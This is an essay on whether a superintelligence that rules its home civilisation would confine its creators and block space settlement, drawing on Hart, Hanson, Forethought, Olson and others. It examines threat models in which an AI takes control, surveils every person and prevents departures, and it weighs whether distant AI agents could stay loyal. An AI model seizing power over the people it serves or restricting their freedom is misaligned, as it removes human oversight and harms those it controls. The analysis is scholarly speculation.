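# Whether advanced AI would limit or halt its creators' expansion into space

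## What expansion means and what it would take

A civilisation that builds an artificial intelligence far more capable than itself might go on to settle other stars, or the AI might keep it at home. People who study AI risk approach this question by asking what a machine would do once it had power over its makers. Others come to it through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They want to explain why the Galaxy looks unsettled, and some of them suspect that AI is part of the reason.

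Expansion means a lasting presence in other star systems that uses their matter and energy. A probe that flies past a star, sends back pictures and then stops working counts only as exploration. The creators are the civilisation that built the AI, together with its descendants. There are then two separate questions, whether the creators expand and whether anything from their world does.

| Outcome | Do the creators expand? | Does anything from their world expand? |
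|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | No | No |
| The AI spreads and its creators do not | No | Yes |
| Both spread | Yes | Yes |
| Only small, quiet probes leave | No | Yes if the probes settle and build, no if they only look |

Even a good argument that an AI would confine its creators leaves open what the AI itself would do with the Milky Way's other 250 billion or so stars, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

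An AI limits expansion when it permits some departures on its own terms, such as by capping the number of ships per century or banning machinery that can copy itself. It halts expansion when it bans all departures and the ban lasts. It replaces its creators when it spreads through space and they do not, whether because they have died out, because it keeps them at home, or because they never left. A halt is more fragile than a limit, because one ship that escapes with the means to build more ships ends it.

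Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and engineering. To forbid anything, such an AI must also be a ruling AI, meaning one that effectively controls its home civilisation and can stop others from leaving. A ruling AI is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A world government could be another. If a civilisation instead has a superintelligence that rules nobody, or several in competition, no single party decides who leaves.

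A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, travels to another star and builds copies of itself from local material, and the copies travel on. The sender has to make only the first few machines, so nearly every estimate that expansion would take few resources relies on some version of the idea.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is named after that question. Astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere in the Galaxy, even though the Galaxy is about ten billion years old, many of its stars are older than the Sun, and intelligent life seems possible on at least some of their planets.

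In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astrophysicist Michael Hart sorted the possible explanations into four kinds: space travel is infeasible, aliens chose not to come or lacked the organisation to do so, they have had too little time, or they came and did not stay. Hart rejected all four and concluded that humans are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy. A ruling AI that forbids departure is an explanation of the second kind, which Hart thought inadequate because it would have to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history.

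In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever stops dead matter from developing into a visibly expanding civilisation. The filter could come early, if life hardly ever starts, or late, if civilisations like humanity's tend to destroy themselves or stay put. An AI that halted all expansion would be a late filter, which humanity has yet to face.

### How long it would take

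To judge whether extraterrestrials had had enough time to reach Earth, Hart asked how long humans would take to reach any given planet. He supposed that they would send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each new colony would send out expeditions of its own. With no pauses, the frontier moves at the speed of the ships and crosses most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. If each colony pauses for about as long as a voyage lasts, the time roughly doubles. Hart was writing about crewed expeditions, although later summaries often attach the number to self-replicating probes.

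A pause as long as one voyage gives a new colony little time to build an industry. But even if every colony waited 5,000 years before launching anything, with hops still 20 light-years long, crossing the Galaxy would take about 17 million years, which is under 0.2 per cent of its age.

Slower ships also make little difference. Sergey Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, assumes a speed of 1 per cent of light speed and estimates that expansion would take about 10,000 years to cover 100 light-years and ten million years to cross the galactic disk. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, cite an older, much more cautious model in which settling the disk takes between 50 million and a billion years. Only the top of that range starts to be significant compared with ten billion years.

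### How much energy it would take

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, takes a probe of 10 kilograms. One per cent of light speed is 3 × 10⁶ metres per second, so the energy of motion is

E = ½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules.

That is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what sunlight delivers to one square kilometre at Earth's distance from the Sun in nine hours. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the same probe at 10 per cent of light speed needs a hundred times as much, 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules. Ivliev compares these amounts with the output of a civilisation that has 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts available, roughly the power of the sunlight reaching a whole planet. At the lower figure, the faster probe takes less than half a second of output.

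Ivliev then imagines a modest programme of one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems he counts within 100 light-years. If each probe that arrives builds two or three more from local material, the network grows to between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

The weakest assumption is the 10-kilogram mass, because nobody knows how to make a factory that light. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas worked out a far more conservative design, a fusion-powered replicator of 500 tonnes that needs 500 years to copy itself. At 1 per cent of light speed, 500 tonnes has 50,000 times the kinetic energy of 10 kilograms, or 2.25 × 10¹⁸ joules. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts produces that much energy in under four minutes, so the conclusion holds even if Ivliev's figure for the mass is far too low.

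Ivliev's figure also leaves out stopping. A probe sent to settle must shed all its speed on arrival, and if it uses a rocket to do so, it must carry the braking fuel the whole way. Hart calculated the fuel needed for a crewed ship travelling at a tenth of light speed. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the fuel's mass as energy. If a third of that energy goes into moving the ship, accelerating a ship of mass M takes 2.14M of fuel, for a total of 3.14M. Slowing down multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship sets out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Travelling at 9 per cent of light speed instead of 10 reduces that to 6.5 times. Armstrong and Sandberg's separately derived figures for a fusion rocket give a factor of about 3.3 for the braking stage, so Hart's number looks sound.

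People are harder to send than machines because a human colony needs life support, shielding, medicine and some way of getting through the trip. Hart's options for the trip were suspended animation, very long lifespans, robot crews with frozen embryos, and ships on which generations live and die. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a crewed ship able to reproduce itself would have a mass of thousands of tonnes. At 10,000 tonnes and a tenth of light speed, its kinetic energy alone would equal about five days of output for the 10¹⁶-watt civilisation. The civilisation could supply that much, but it is a million times the energy of Ivliev's probe at the same speed. Energy requirements therefore slightly favour sending machines rather than their makers, even if no AI forbids anything.

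### Other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the argument to much greater distances. They asked what it would take to send a replicator to every galaxy a probe can reach before the expansion of the universe carries that galaxy out of range.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining, the mined material is made into solar collectors that orbit the Sun, and the collectors beam back energy for more mining. On their assumptions, including five years to turn rock into a working collector, this cycle would dismantle Mercury in 31 years and leave a swarm of collectors that catches a third of the Sun's light. Fixed launchers would then send out the probes, which would not stop at stars along the way.

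The version that needs the most energy sends two fusion-braked probes to each of 762 million galaxies, with a combined kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in an hour. Powering the launches would take six hours of the Sun's output, because the swarm captures a third of the light and the launchers waste half the energy.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Launch energy, 30-gram replicator | Launch energy, 500-tonne replicator |
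|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes of the swarm's output | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last two columns matter more than the six-hour figure. The 30-gram replicator is a guess based on nature, where an acorn weighing about a gram grows into a tree, and no one knows how to make one. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, the project would use all the energy captured from a star for centuries or millennia. That is still brief by cosmic standards, but a civilisation could no longer treat expansion as a minor project.

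If these estimates are even roughly right, a lack of resources alone would not keep a mature civilisation at home. It would stay only if those able to go did not want to, or if something stopped them. Because expansion would take so few resources, many groups might need stopping. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that as a civilisation's energy grows, smaller and smaller groups within it come close to being able to launch on their own. A government's decision against expansion would therefore not be enough to prevent it if, for example, a religious sect could launch its own probe.

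### Where the estimates could fail

Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms hits with the energy of a grenade, and they send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one gets through. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond the local group of galaxies would become problematic. The results are even more sensitive to rocket efficiency, because launch mass grows exponentially as exhaust speed falls. For a fusion probe that brakes from 80 per cent of light speed, cutting the exhaust speed by a tenth more than quadruples the launch mass.

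Both problems are smaller for travel between neighbouring stars. The same loss of exhaust speed adds only about 14 per cent to the mass of a ship that brakes from a tenth of light speed. At 1 per cent of light speed, an equally tough probe can survive hitting a grain some 120,000 times heavier, although space is much dustier inside a galaxy than between galaxies. The case for reaching other stars is therefore much less fragile than the case for reaching other galaxies.

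Slow travel instead requires endurance. A probe at 1 per cent of light speed would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years, and would then have to restart, find an asteroid and begin manufacturing. No one has tested a machine for anywhere near that long, or built one that can turn raw rock into a working copy of itself, computer chips included. Ivliev treats full replication as a demanding and dangerous requirement and settles for partial copying, local repair and spare parts, which is easier but still far beyond present practice.

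Armstrong and Sandberg allow that there may also be a fundamental limit on automation, on accelerating large objects or on how long machines keep working. They find this unlikely, partly because the limit would have to apply to every technology that any species ever invents. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since a limit set by physics would apply to all of them. Their stronger argument is that no one has found a theoretical reason to expect such a limit. If there is one, the AI's goals hardly matter, because expansion would be impossible anyway.

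### How far off it is

Industry beyond Earth has barely begun. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved parts of the plan that November, with a first working satellite due by 2033 (TechRadar, *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*). All of the satellites would stay within 2,000 kilometres of the ground, and no system off Earth can yet copy or repair itself without supplies from Earth. Ivliev guesses that self-extending industry able to launch interstellar probes is 50 to 200 years away, an estimate he calls heuristic.

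## The argument that a ruling AI would keep everyone at home

If expansion takes so few resources, an AI that kept everyone at home would need some reason other than cost. It might, for instance, be unable to trust whoever left. One compact version of this argument comes from Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a website for people who invent fictional worlds, and the question-and-answer site Codidact keeps a copy. The author of *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* imagines a superintelligence that has taken or received control of its civilisation, and calls it the Ruler. The author offers the argument as a hypothesis and admits to knowing little about research on security and trust. It has six steps:

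1. A superintelligence comes to control its home civilisation.
2. Large, complex operations far from home need intelligent agents that can act on their own.
3. Nobody can certify that such agents are loyal, not even a superintelligent designer.
4. An enemy can jam or forge the messages between the ruler and its agents.
5. A disloyal colony could ruin everything, while a loyal one would bring almost no benefit for perhaps hundreds of millions of years.
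6. The ruler therefore stays home and stops everyone else from leaving.

Premises 2 to 4 are physical and technical claims that depend on things like light delay, copying errors and goal drift. Better engineering could make them false. Premise 5 is a claim about goals, because how much a ruler stands to lose or gain depends on what it wants.

The author gives most attention to premise 3. A superintelligence has the clear advantage, as a designer, of being able to employ agents much simpler than itself, but the author doubts that this is enough. If humans can build a superintelligence, roughly human intelligence suffices to build one, so an agent clever enough to run a planet could build a rival to the ruler. Such an agent might also need some internal reward system, like dopamine in humans, which could give it interests of its own. The author suspects that people live in relative peace partly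 because they can all hurt one another, as nuclear powers can.

The author concedes on premise 4 that quantum encryption could probably prevent tampering with messages in transit. Jamming remains possible, however, and a colony cut off during a war or a first meeting with aliens would have to decide for itself what to do.

The argument allows for several exceptions. The ruling AI could listen for alien signals, send out simple probes and permit some activity in the home system, within the area it could monitor without intelligent agents. That area might be much smaller than the system. The AI might also move to a younger or larger star, perhaps leaving an unintelligent power plant around the old one, though this would be more a relocation than an expansion.

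The last and widest exception is that a ruler might expand if it had a final goal that mattered more to it than power and security. The author's example is an AI with no selfish goals that releases copies of itself to spread goodness through the universe, though even copies with identical goals could clash, since each would act on what it saw locally. This exception is hard to reconcile with the author's other suggestion, that the conclusion holds by default whatever the ruler ultimately wants. The conclusion holds only for rulers that care more about keeping what they have than about what they could do elsewhere.

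### The same ban from a human government

The author thinks a human emperor with the same goals would reach the same conclusion. Hanson's argument involves neither an emperor nor an AI. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that human governments have long grown in scale and supposes that within a few centuries a strong world government will manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of values between generations. Independent colonies would threaten that control because they could let their populations explode, adopt other values and build industries that outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of whoever runs the central government.

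The authorities could try to control colonies tightly instead of banning them. Hanson thinks this would be very hard, because colonists light years away cannot wait for approval, and giving them an equal say would make every decision much slower. Control could also fail if a single group escaped and kept expanding, even if it succeeded everywhere else. That risk grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. So a government that prized its regulations might be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable limit.

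Hanson's version rests on weaker assumptions about both the colonists and the ruler than the control argument does. A colony would be threat enough if it grew faster than the rules allowed, even if it never betrayed anyone or attacked the home world. The ruler would only have to value its own regulations.

There is little evidence that any government would maintain such a ban. Hanson's own example of a civilisation that may have done so is the one behind UFOs, if UFOs are alien at all. Readers of his post offered cases from human history. One wrote that imperial Rome stopped expanding because conquest produced popular generals who threatened the emperor, and that Ming China gave up its great ocean fleets and moved whole communities away from the coast. The Roman case is the closer match, because the emperor feared his own agents. But both examples concern a ruler's decision to stop, and a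 ban on settling the stars would also have to outlast that ruler.

### What an AI ruler would add

Human regimes have trouble lasting partly because their leaders die. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), called succession the key to how long totalitarian states survive. Such a state has to expose future leaders to the outside world or fall behind its rivals, and what they see there can destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore most feared a technology that solves the succession problem and a move towards world government, and a ruling AI would be both.

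In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how long such a regime could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An AGI need not age, and copies stored in many places would survive an accident or an assassination. The analysis also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and succession matters less than Caplan thought.

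Perhaps more importantly, an AI ruler could do without human supporters. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces take part or stand aside. If machines under its control ran the army, the power stations and the factories, humans could not bring down the regime by refusing to work for it.

Surveillance would also become far more thorough. Forethought considers an extreme case in which each person has an AI watching them constantly. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Renting that much computing power for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Forethought notes that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the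 cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year, and AI might also make society much richer, so watching every human looks affordable in the long run.

Watching other AIs is harder, because a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable one was doing. The regime might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own. Forethought's case also assumes that engineers can build AIs that stay loyal, which premise 3 of the control argument denies. Both can be true only if engineers can keep AIs loyal near home, where other AIs can test and reset a suspect machine, but not far away.

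An AI ruler would have no advantage over a human government in dealing with distance, since a colony would be equally far from both. Durability doesn't give an AI ruler a reason to forbid settlement either. Forethought argues that an AGI-run institution could preserve a wide variety of goals for millions of years, so a ruler that favoured settlement could last as long as one that forbade it. A reader of Hanson's blog asked why a superintelligence with bad goals should be less worrying than a world government with bad goals. The reply was that many risks come from any powerful descendants and only a few are specific to AI. A ban on settlement is mostly a general risk, because AI would make the ban easier to maintain, but the reasons for it would be much the same without AI.

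### If there is no single ruler

Premise 1 could fail because no single AI ever takes control. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, judged it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. But he counted a democratic world republic, and even a self-enforcing shared moral code, as possible singletons, so a ruling AI would be less likely than a singleton of any kind. People might also create a ruling AI on purpose. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AGI with the goal of enforcing a constitution and the power to do so.

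Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is more cautious, pointing out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A sudden acceleration in growth might give one country or AI an overwhelming lead, but several might accelerate at about the same time, leaving none with such a lead.

Assadi mainly discusses what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but more numerous, and who took nearly all the good land over thousands of years. In space, settlers who used resources for other purposes might gradually lose out to those who used them only for further settlement. Hanson had modelled such a process in *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998), where selection eventually determines how colonists at the frontier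 behave. If several AIs share a home system, the Galaxy stays empty only if all of them refrain from expanding.

Assadi argues that choice can override this kind of competition only under at least one of three conditions: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. He turns them into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

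Assadi does not recommend specific probabilities. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50 per cent chance, coordination a 40 per cent chance if there is no such government, and defensive advantage a 30 per cent chance if both fail. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent.

A ban on expansion requires more than Assadi's question does. A strong defence lets those at home ignore their competitors, but it does not keep anyone there, and it protects a runaway colony from punishment. Only a world government or coordination could sustain a ban. On the same invented numbers, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 per cent. The chance of a ban is at most that, because whoever held the power might not want one. A strong defence would also weaken premise 5, since a colony that could not conquer its home world would be less dangerous to it.

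Some writers expect rival AIs to coordinate far better than humans, because each could show the others its code to prove that it would keep a promise, such as a promise to stay home. Assadi is not convinced, because if future AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or change than human brains are for humans. Inspecting code can fail even with ordinary software. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write a nuclear inspection program that looked honest but passed fake warheads as real, and the winning entry did so by changing how many bytes of data the program compared.

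Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s assigned fishing spots by lot, rotated through them daily and policed the system themselves. A fisher who took someone else's spot could expect to be caught when its rightful user arrived. A treaty against space settlement would need much better inspection than a fishery does, because a rival AI could secretly launch a self-replicating probe that might be beyond reach before anyone noticed.

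Timing also matters, because if settlers leave before anyone can stop them, the speed of light may permanently divide civilisation into competing factions. In a LessWrong discussion titled *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, one participant replied that only a world government could enforce such a delay. Another view in the thread is that a superintelligence built later could still bring the factions under control. That is plausible for Mars, which is minutes away by radio, but much less plausible for colonies spread over hundreds of light years.

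### Why the ruler must stop everyone else

The control argument implies that an AI unwilling to expand into space would also stop others from going. A colony founded by others would pose every danger of one founded by the AI, and the AI would have even less reason to trust inhabitants it had not designed. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also supports this conclusion, because a world government on Earth would not count as one if independent space colonies were within reach. The AI could therefore lose its supremacy by letting people leave, even if the colonists stayed friendly.

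Forethought lists unauthorised space travel among the few things that a dominant institution may have to prevent, but adds that escape would probably pose no danger if the institution had already sent out its own settlers and controlled all the resources within reach. A ruler that fears independent colonies therefore has reason to occupy the Galaxy first if it trusts its agents, or to block all departures if it does not. Both policies keep the creators from settling space freely, but only blocking departures keeps everything from their world at home.

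Stopping people from leaving would also require agents to enforce the ban. Neptune is about four light-hours from the Sun, so a police force near Neptune would need some independence, and premises 2 and 3 would apply to it as well. The control argument relies on unintelligent surveillance instead, but the people trying to evade it would be intelligent. The ruler could solve this by keeping everyone very close to home, perhaps on a single planet. This is consistent with the argument, and it would confine the creators much more severely than a ban on interstellar travel.

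### Whether a ban could last

Another reader of Hanson's post wrote that North Korea has the world's strictest limits on emigration, yet thousands of people escape every year. The reader wondered what sort of tyranny could keep that number at zero forever. The comparison is weak in one respect, because North Korea's border guards are human and can take bribes. But enforcing an interstellar ban would be a much bigger task. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a ban must keep the risk of a successful escape below about one in 100 million each year. A million years is short compared with the age of the Galaxy, so settlers who left after the ban collapsed would still have ample time to cross the Galaxy.

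Bans like this would have to be even more reliable to explain much of the Great Filter. Hanson (2010) reasoned in *Beware future filters* that if even a tenth of the filter, measured logarithmically, lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of starting a visible wave of settlement. If the cause were deliberate restraint, humanity would have to be more than 99 per cent likely to keep trying to prevent expansion forever, and to succeed.

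A capable ruler would have some advantages in policing departures, because it could learn from failed attempts and watch for the energy and industry a launch requires. Even Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe would take half a day's output from a large one-gigawatt power station, and few groups today could use that much energy in secret. Once energy was plentiful enough for small groups to launch, the ruler would have to ration power or monitor every large machine.

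Hanson has also worried that a world government would decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares it with other systems that deteriorate as they age. Programmers add features to software until its parts depend on one another so heavily that further changes become impractical, and they usually end up replacing it. Legal codes grow more tangled, old firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms, however, tend to keep innovating. Hanson leaves open which group a world government belongs to, but the lack of outside competition suggests it would decay. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that even effective government can make things worse, because a society shielded from competition can drift further into dysfunction.

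An AI ruler is software, so Hanson's comparison applies to it quite directly. But software deteriorates largely because its users and surroundings keep changing, and a ruler could slow this deterioration by freezing technology and society. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. However, the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within one or two billion years, and a ruler that had stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave. It would also be at a disadvantage if an expanding alien civilisation arrived. Hanson thinks a government could put off worrying about a threat perhaps a billion years away.

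Decay would not necessarily lead to expansion either. People might still be able to build starships after a government collapsed gently, but nobody would be left to go if the collapse destroyed their civilisation. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he has long feared that a world government might rot, commit civilisational suicide or forbid colonisation. He expects that one built on present forms of government would probably not last long, and he worries more about a competent government with the wrong goal. His example is futarchy, his own proposal to let betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed aims. If told to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping residents happy, such a government might suppress all rivals as its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. A ruling AI with those instructions could do the same without being hostile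 to its creators.

### Sending a guard with every ship

Step 6 also overlooks that people could be allowed to leave under supervision. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent guard. The paper accepts much of Hanson's diagnosis. A distant capital cannot punish a crime that it may not hear about for millions of years, so enforcement has to be local and preventive. The guard would hold overwhelming power in its colony, block a short list of extremely dangerous acts, and let no new probe leave without a copy of itself. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

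Under this scheme the creators could expand, but a central code would still bind them wherever they went. The proposal calls for delay until people have settled the rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits, but a delay of centuries hardly matters to a project that takes millions of years. The guards could also fail. One bug could compromise every colony at once if the guards were all identical, while using different guards would create more chances for one of them to be faulty, and one lawless star system might be enough for disaster.

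The plan's own proponents say they would probably oppose it if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. Premise 3 is therefore the main point of dispute between the case for guards and the case for a ban. A superintelligence that can build an agent that stays loyal without supervision can let its creators leave and send the agent with them. Otherwise, the guard would be more dangerous than anyone else on the ship.

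## Whether control survives interstellar distance

A guard that travels with colonists has to stay loyal without help from home, because no message can travel faster than light. Even in the nearest star system, a colony would wait more than eight years for a reply.

| Destination | Distance (light-years) | Time for a question and an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 | 8.5 years |
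| A star 100 light-years away | 100 | 200 years |
| The far side of the Galaxy's disk | up to 100,000 | up to 200,000 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million | 5 million years |

Letters between European capitals and their colonies took months, and officials overseas often acted first and reported later. A digital mind could do far more during a delay. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a human, the wait for an answer from Proxima Centauri would amount to 8,500 years of thought, longer than recorded history. It might also be able to rewrite parts of its own code in seconds.

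A long time to think does not necessarily change a digital mind's goals. Unlike a human society, a digital mind can store part of itself exactly as it was, run more slowly, or switch off between tasks. Delay stops a ruler from correcting goal drift, in which the goals of a colony or copy move away over time from what its maker intended. But whether drift happens at all depends on how the ruler designed the colony.

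A ruler could also try to make the delays matter less. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider moving a whole civilisation to a place where general relativity makes its clocks run slower than those in the rest of the Galaxy. A digital civilisation could get much the same effect by slowing its computers. Slowing down would help a ruler only if every colony did the same, since a colony that secretly ran at full speed would have far more time to think and build than its supervisors.

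### When a colony can never report back

An answer always arrives eventually within the Galaxy, but it may never arrive between distant galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries apart any galaxies that gravity does not hold together. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how this limits communication within a civilisation that spreads from one galaxy in all directions at a constant average speed.

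Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, treats distance as a budget. Light that leaves home today can reach only those galaxies that are now within 16.6 billion light-years, however long it travels. Call that distance R_max. A ship that travels at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy now at distance R uses up R/v of the budget, which is how far light would have gone in the same time. Each later message between the colony and home, in either direction, uses up another R. The greatest distance Rₙ at which they can still exchange n messages therefore satisfies

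Rₙ/v + nRₙ = R_max, so Rₙ = vR_max / (1 + vn).

Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final civilisation that lies within Rₙ is 1/(1 + vn)³. For a single message home, n is 1, and the share falls to one half when v is about 0.26. If the civilisation expands faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, signals from most of its final volume can never reach its home galaxy.

Correcting a colony, though, takes two messages, because the ruler has to hear about the trouble before sending an order back. By the same formula, half the final volume is already beyond correction at 13 per cent of light speed.

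| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Share of final volume that can never signal home | Share that can never signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 42% |
| 26% | 50% | 72% |
| 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 83% | 94% |
| Almost 100% | 88% | 96% |

Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic plans use launch speeds of 50 to 99 per cent of light speed, all well above Olson's threshold. A controller in the home galaxy could still broadcast orders to many of the silent colonies but would never learn whether they obeyed.

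None of this applies to settling the Milky Way, because gravity holds the Galaxy and its nearest neighbours together. Just beyond them, the limit still allows many exchanges. Olson estimates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages over the rest of time with NGC 300, a galaxy six million light-years away. The estimate for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, is about 70.

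The same horizon also protects the ruler, because a colony that can never get a signal to the home galaxy can never get a warship there either. The colonies most completely beyond control therefore pose no direct threat to the home galaxy.

### Why one culture would become many

Even where messages get through, they may arrive too late to hold a civilisation together. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) concluded that a civilisation spread over many stars would not behave as a single unit. A culture depends on people acting together, which becomes harder as messages take longer to arrive and the threat of force becomes more remote. For example, the colonies of the European powers developed their own cultures, and the European powers kept control of some of them only at great military expense.

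Radio can coordinate a planet, but not stars so far apart that signals take decades to travel between them. Wright and colleagues argue that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not control colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. They expect many separate cultures with a common origin and no central coordination. A home government that disliked settlement could not count on its colonies to agree. Europe as a whole showed little interest in crossing the Atlantic before the fifteenth century, but groups of Europeans crossed it twice.

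A ruler could not solve the problem by settling only nearby stars, because those stars drift apart. Neighbouring stars typically move relative to one another at around a ten-thousandth of light speed, or ten light-years every 100,000 years. Over a few hundred million years, this would scatter a compact group of colonies across the Galaxy.

These arguments are much more convincing for the creators than for an AI. Human cultures change partly because people die and their children grow up differently. The reach of an AI ruler that never dies would not be limited by its lifespan, and its colonies could be copies of itself. Distance would still prevent the copies from making decisions together, and they would learn different things in different places, but their goals would not necessarily change.

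Drift in goals need not stop expansion either. Olson points out that settlement continues as long as the settlers of each new galaxy have some reason of their own to settle the next one, even if the original goals have changed. A ruler could accept a lot of drift if it only wants its world's descendants to fill the universe, but not if it wants obedience.

### The chance that at least one colony fails

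The more colonies there are, the more chances there are for one of them to go wrong. Suppose that each colony has a chance p of turning against the ruler at some point in its existence, and that n colonies are independent of one another. The chance that all of them stay loyal is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, Ivliev's count of the star systems within 100 light-years, then P is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A rebellion somewhere in this region, only 200 light-years across, would be more likely than not even if each colony were 99.99 per cent reliable. Keeping the overall risk below 1 per cent would require a p of about one in a million, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for all 250 billion or so stars in the Galaxy.

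Engineers can make some failures, such as copying errors, extremely rare. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that a computer can find and repair damaged ones. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and a machine can reject any copy whose checksum does not match. A randomly damaged copy would pass a good 256-bit checksum about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes several layers of error detection and correction to keep probes from mutating as they multiply.

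A colony could also run three copies of its controlling mind and act only when at least two agree. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability e, the vote fails with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

If e is 0.0001, the chance of failure in each colony is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the chance of at least one failure among 10,000 colonies falls from 63 per cent to 0.03 per cent. With seven copies in each colony, the chance of a failure anywhere in the Galaxy would be below 0.1 per cent.

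The designer could also make the goals permanent by storing them in memory that the colony cannot alter while it goes on learning about everything else. But an agent would still have to interpret them. An order to protect the colonists might mean something very different to a mind that had been learning for 10,000 years, even if its wording had not changed.

These calculations also assume that colonies fail independently, but colonies built to one design would not. If every copy misreads an instruction in the same way, neither voting nor checksums will reveal the error. Suppose p comes entirely from one hidden flaw that all the colonies share, and that whatever triggers it in one colony triggers it in all of them. The chance of at least one failure then falls from 63 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but any failure would affect all 10,000 colonies. A ruler that could survive one rebel colony but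 not thousands might therefore prefer to vary its designs.

### Probes that run wild

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because of the risks of copying. They were replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that other civilisations do not exist, since their probes would otherwise have reached the Solar System. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) recounts that Sagan and Newman feared a mutation might lead probes to wipe out their makers' home world, or that probes might escape every limit on their numbers and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. *Science Fiction and the Probe*, a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, adds that they saw a danger to any other species the probes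 met.

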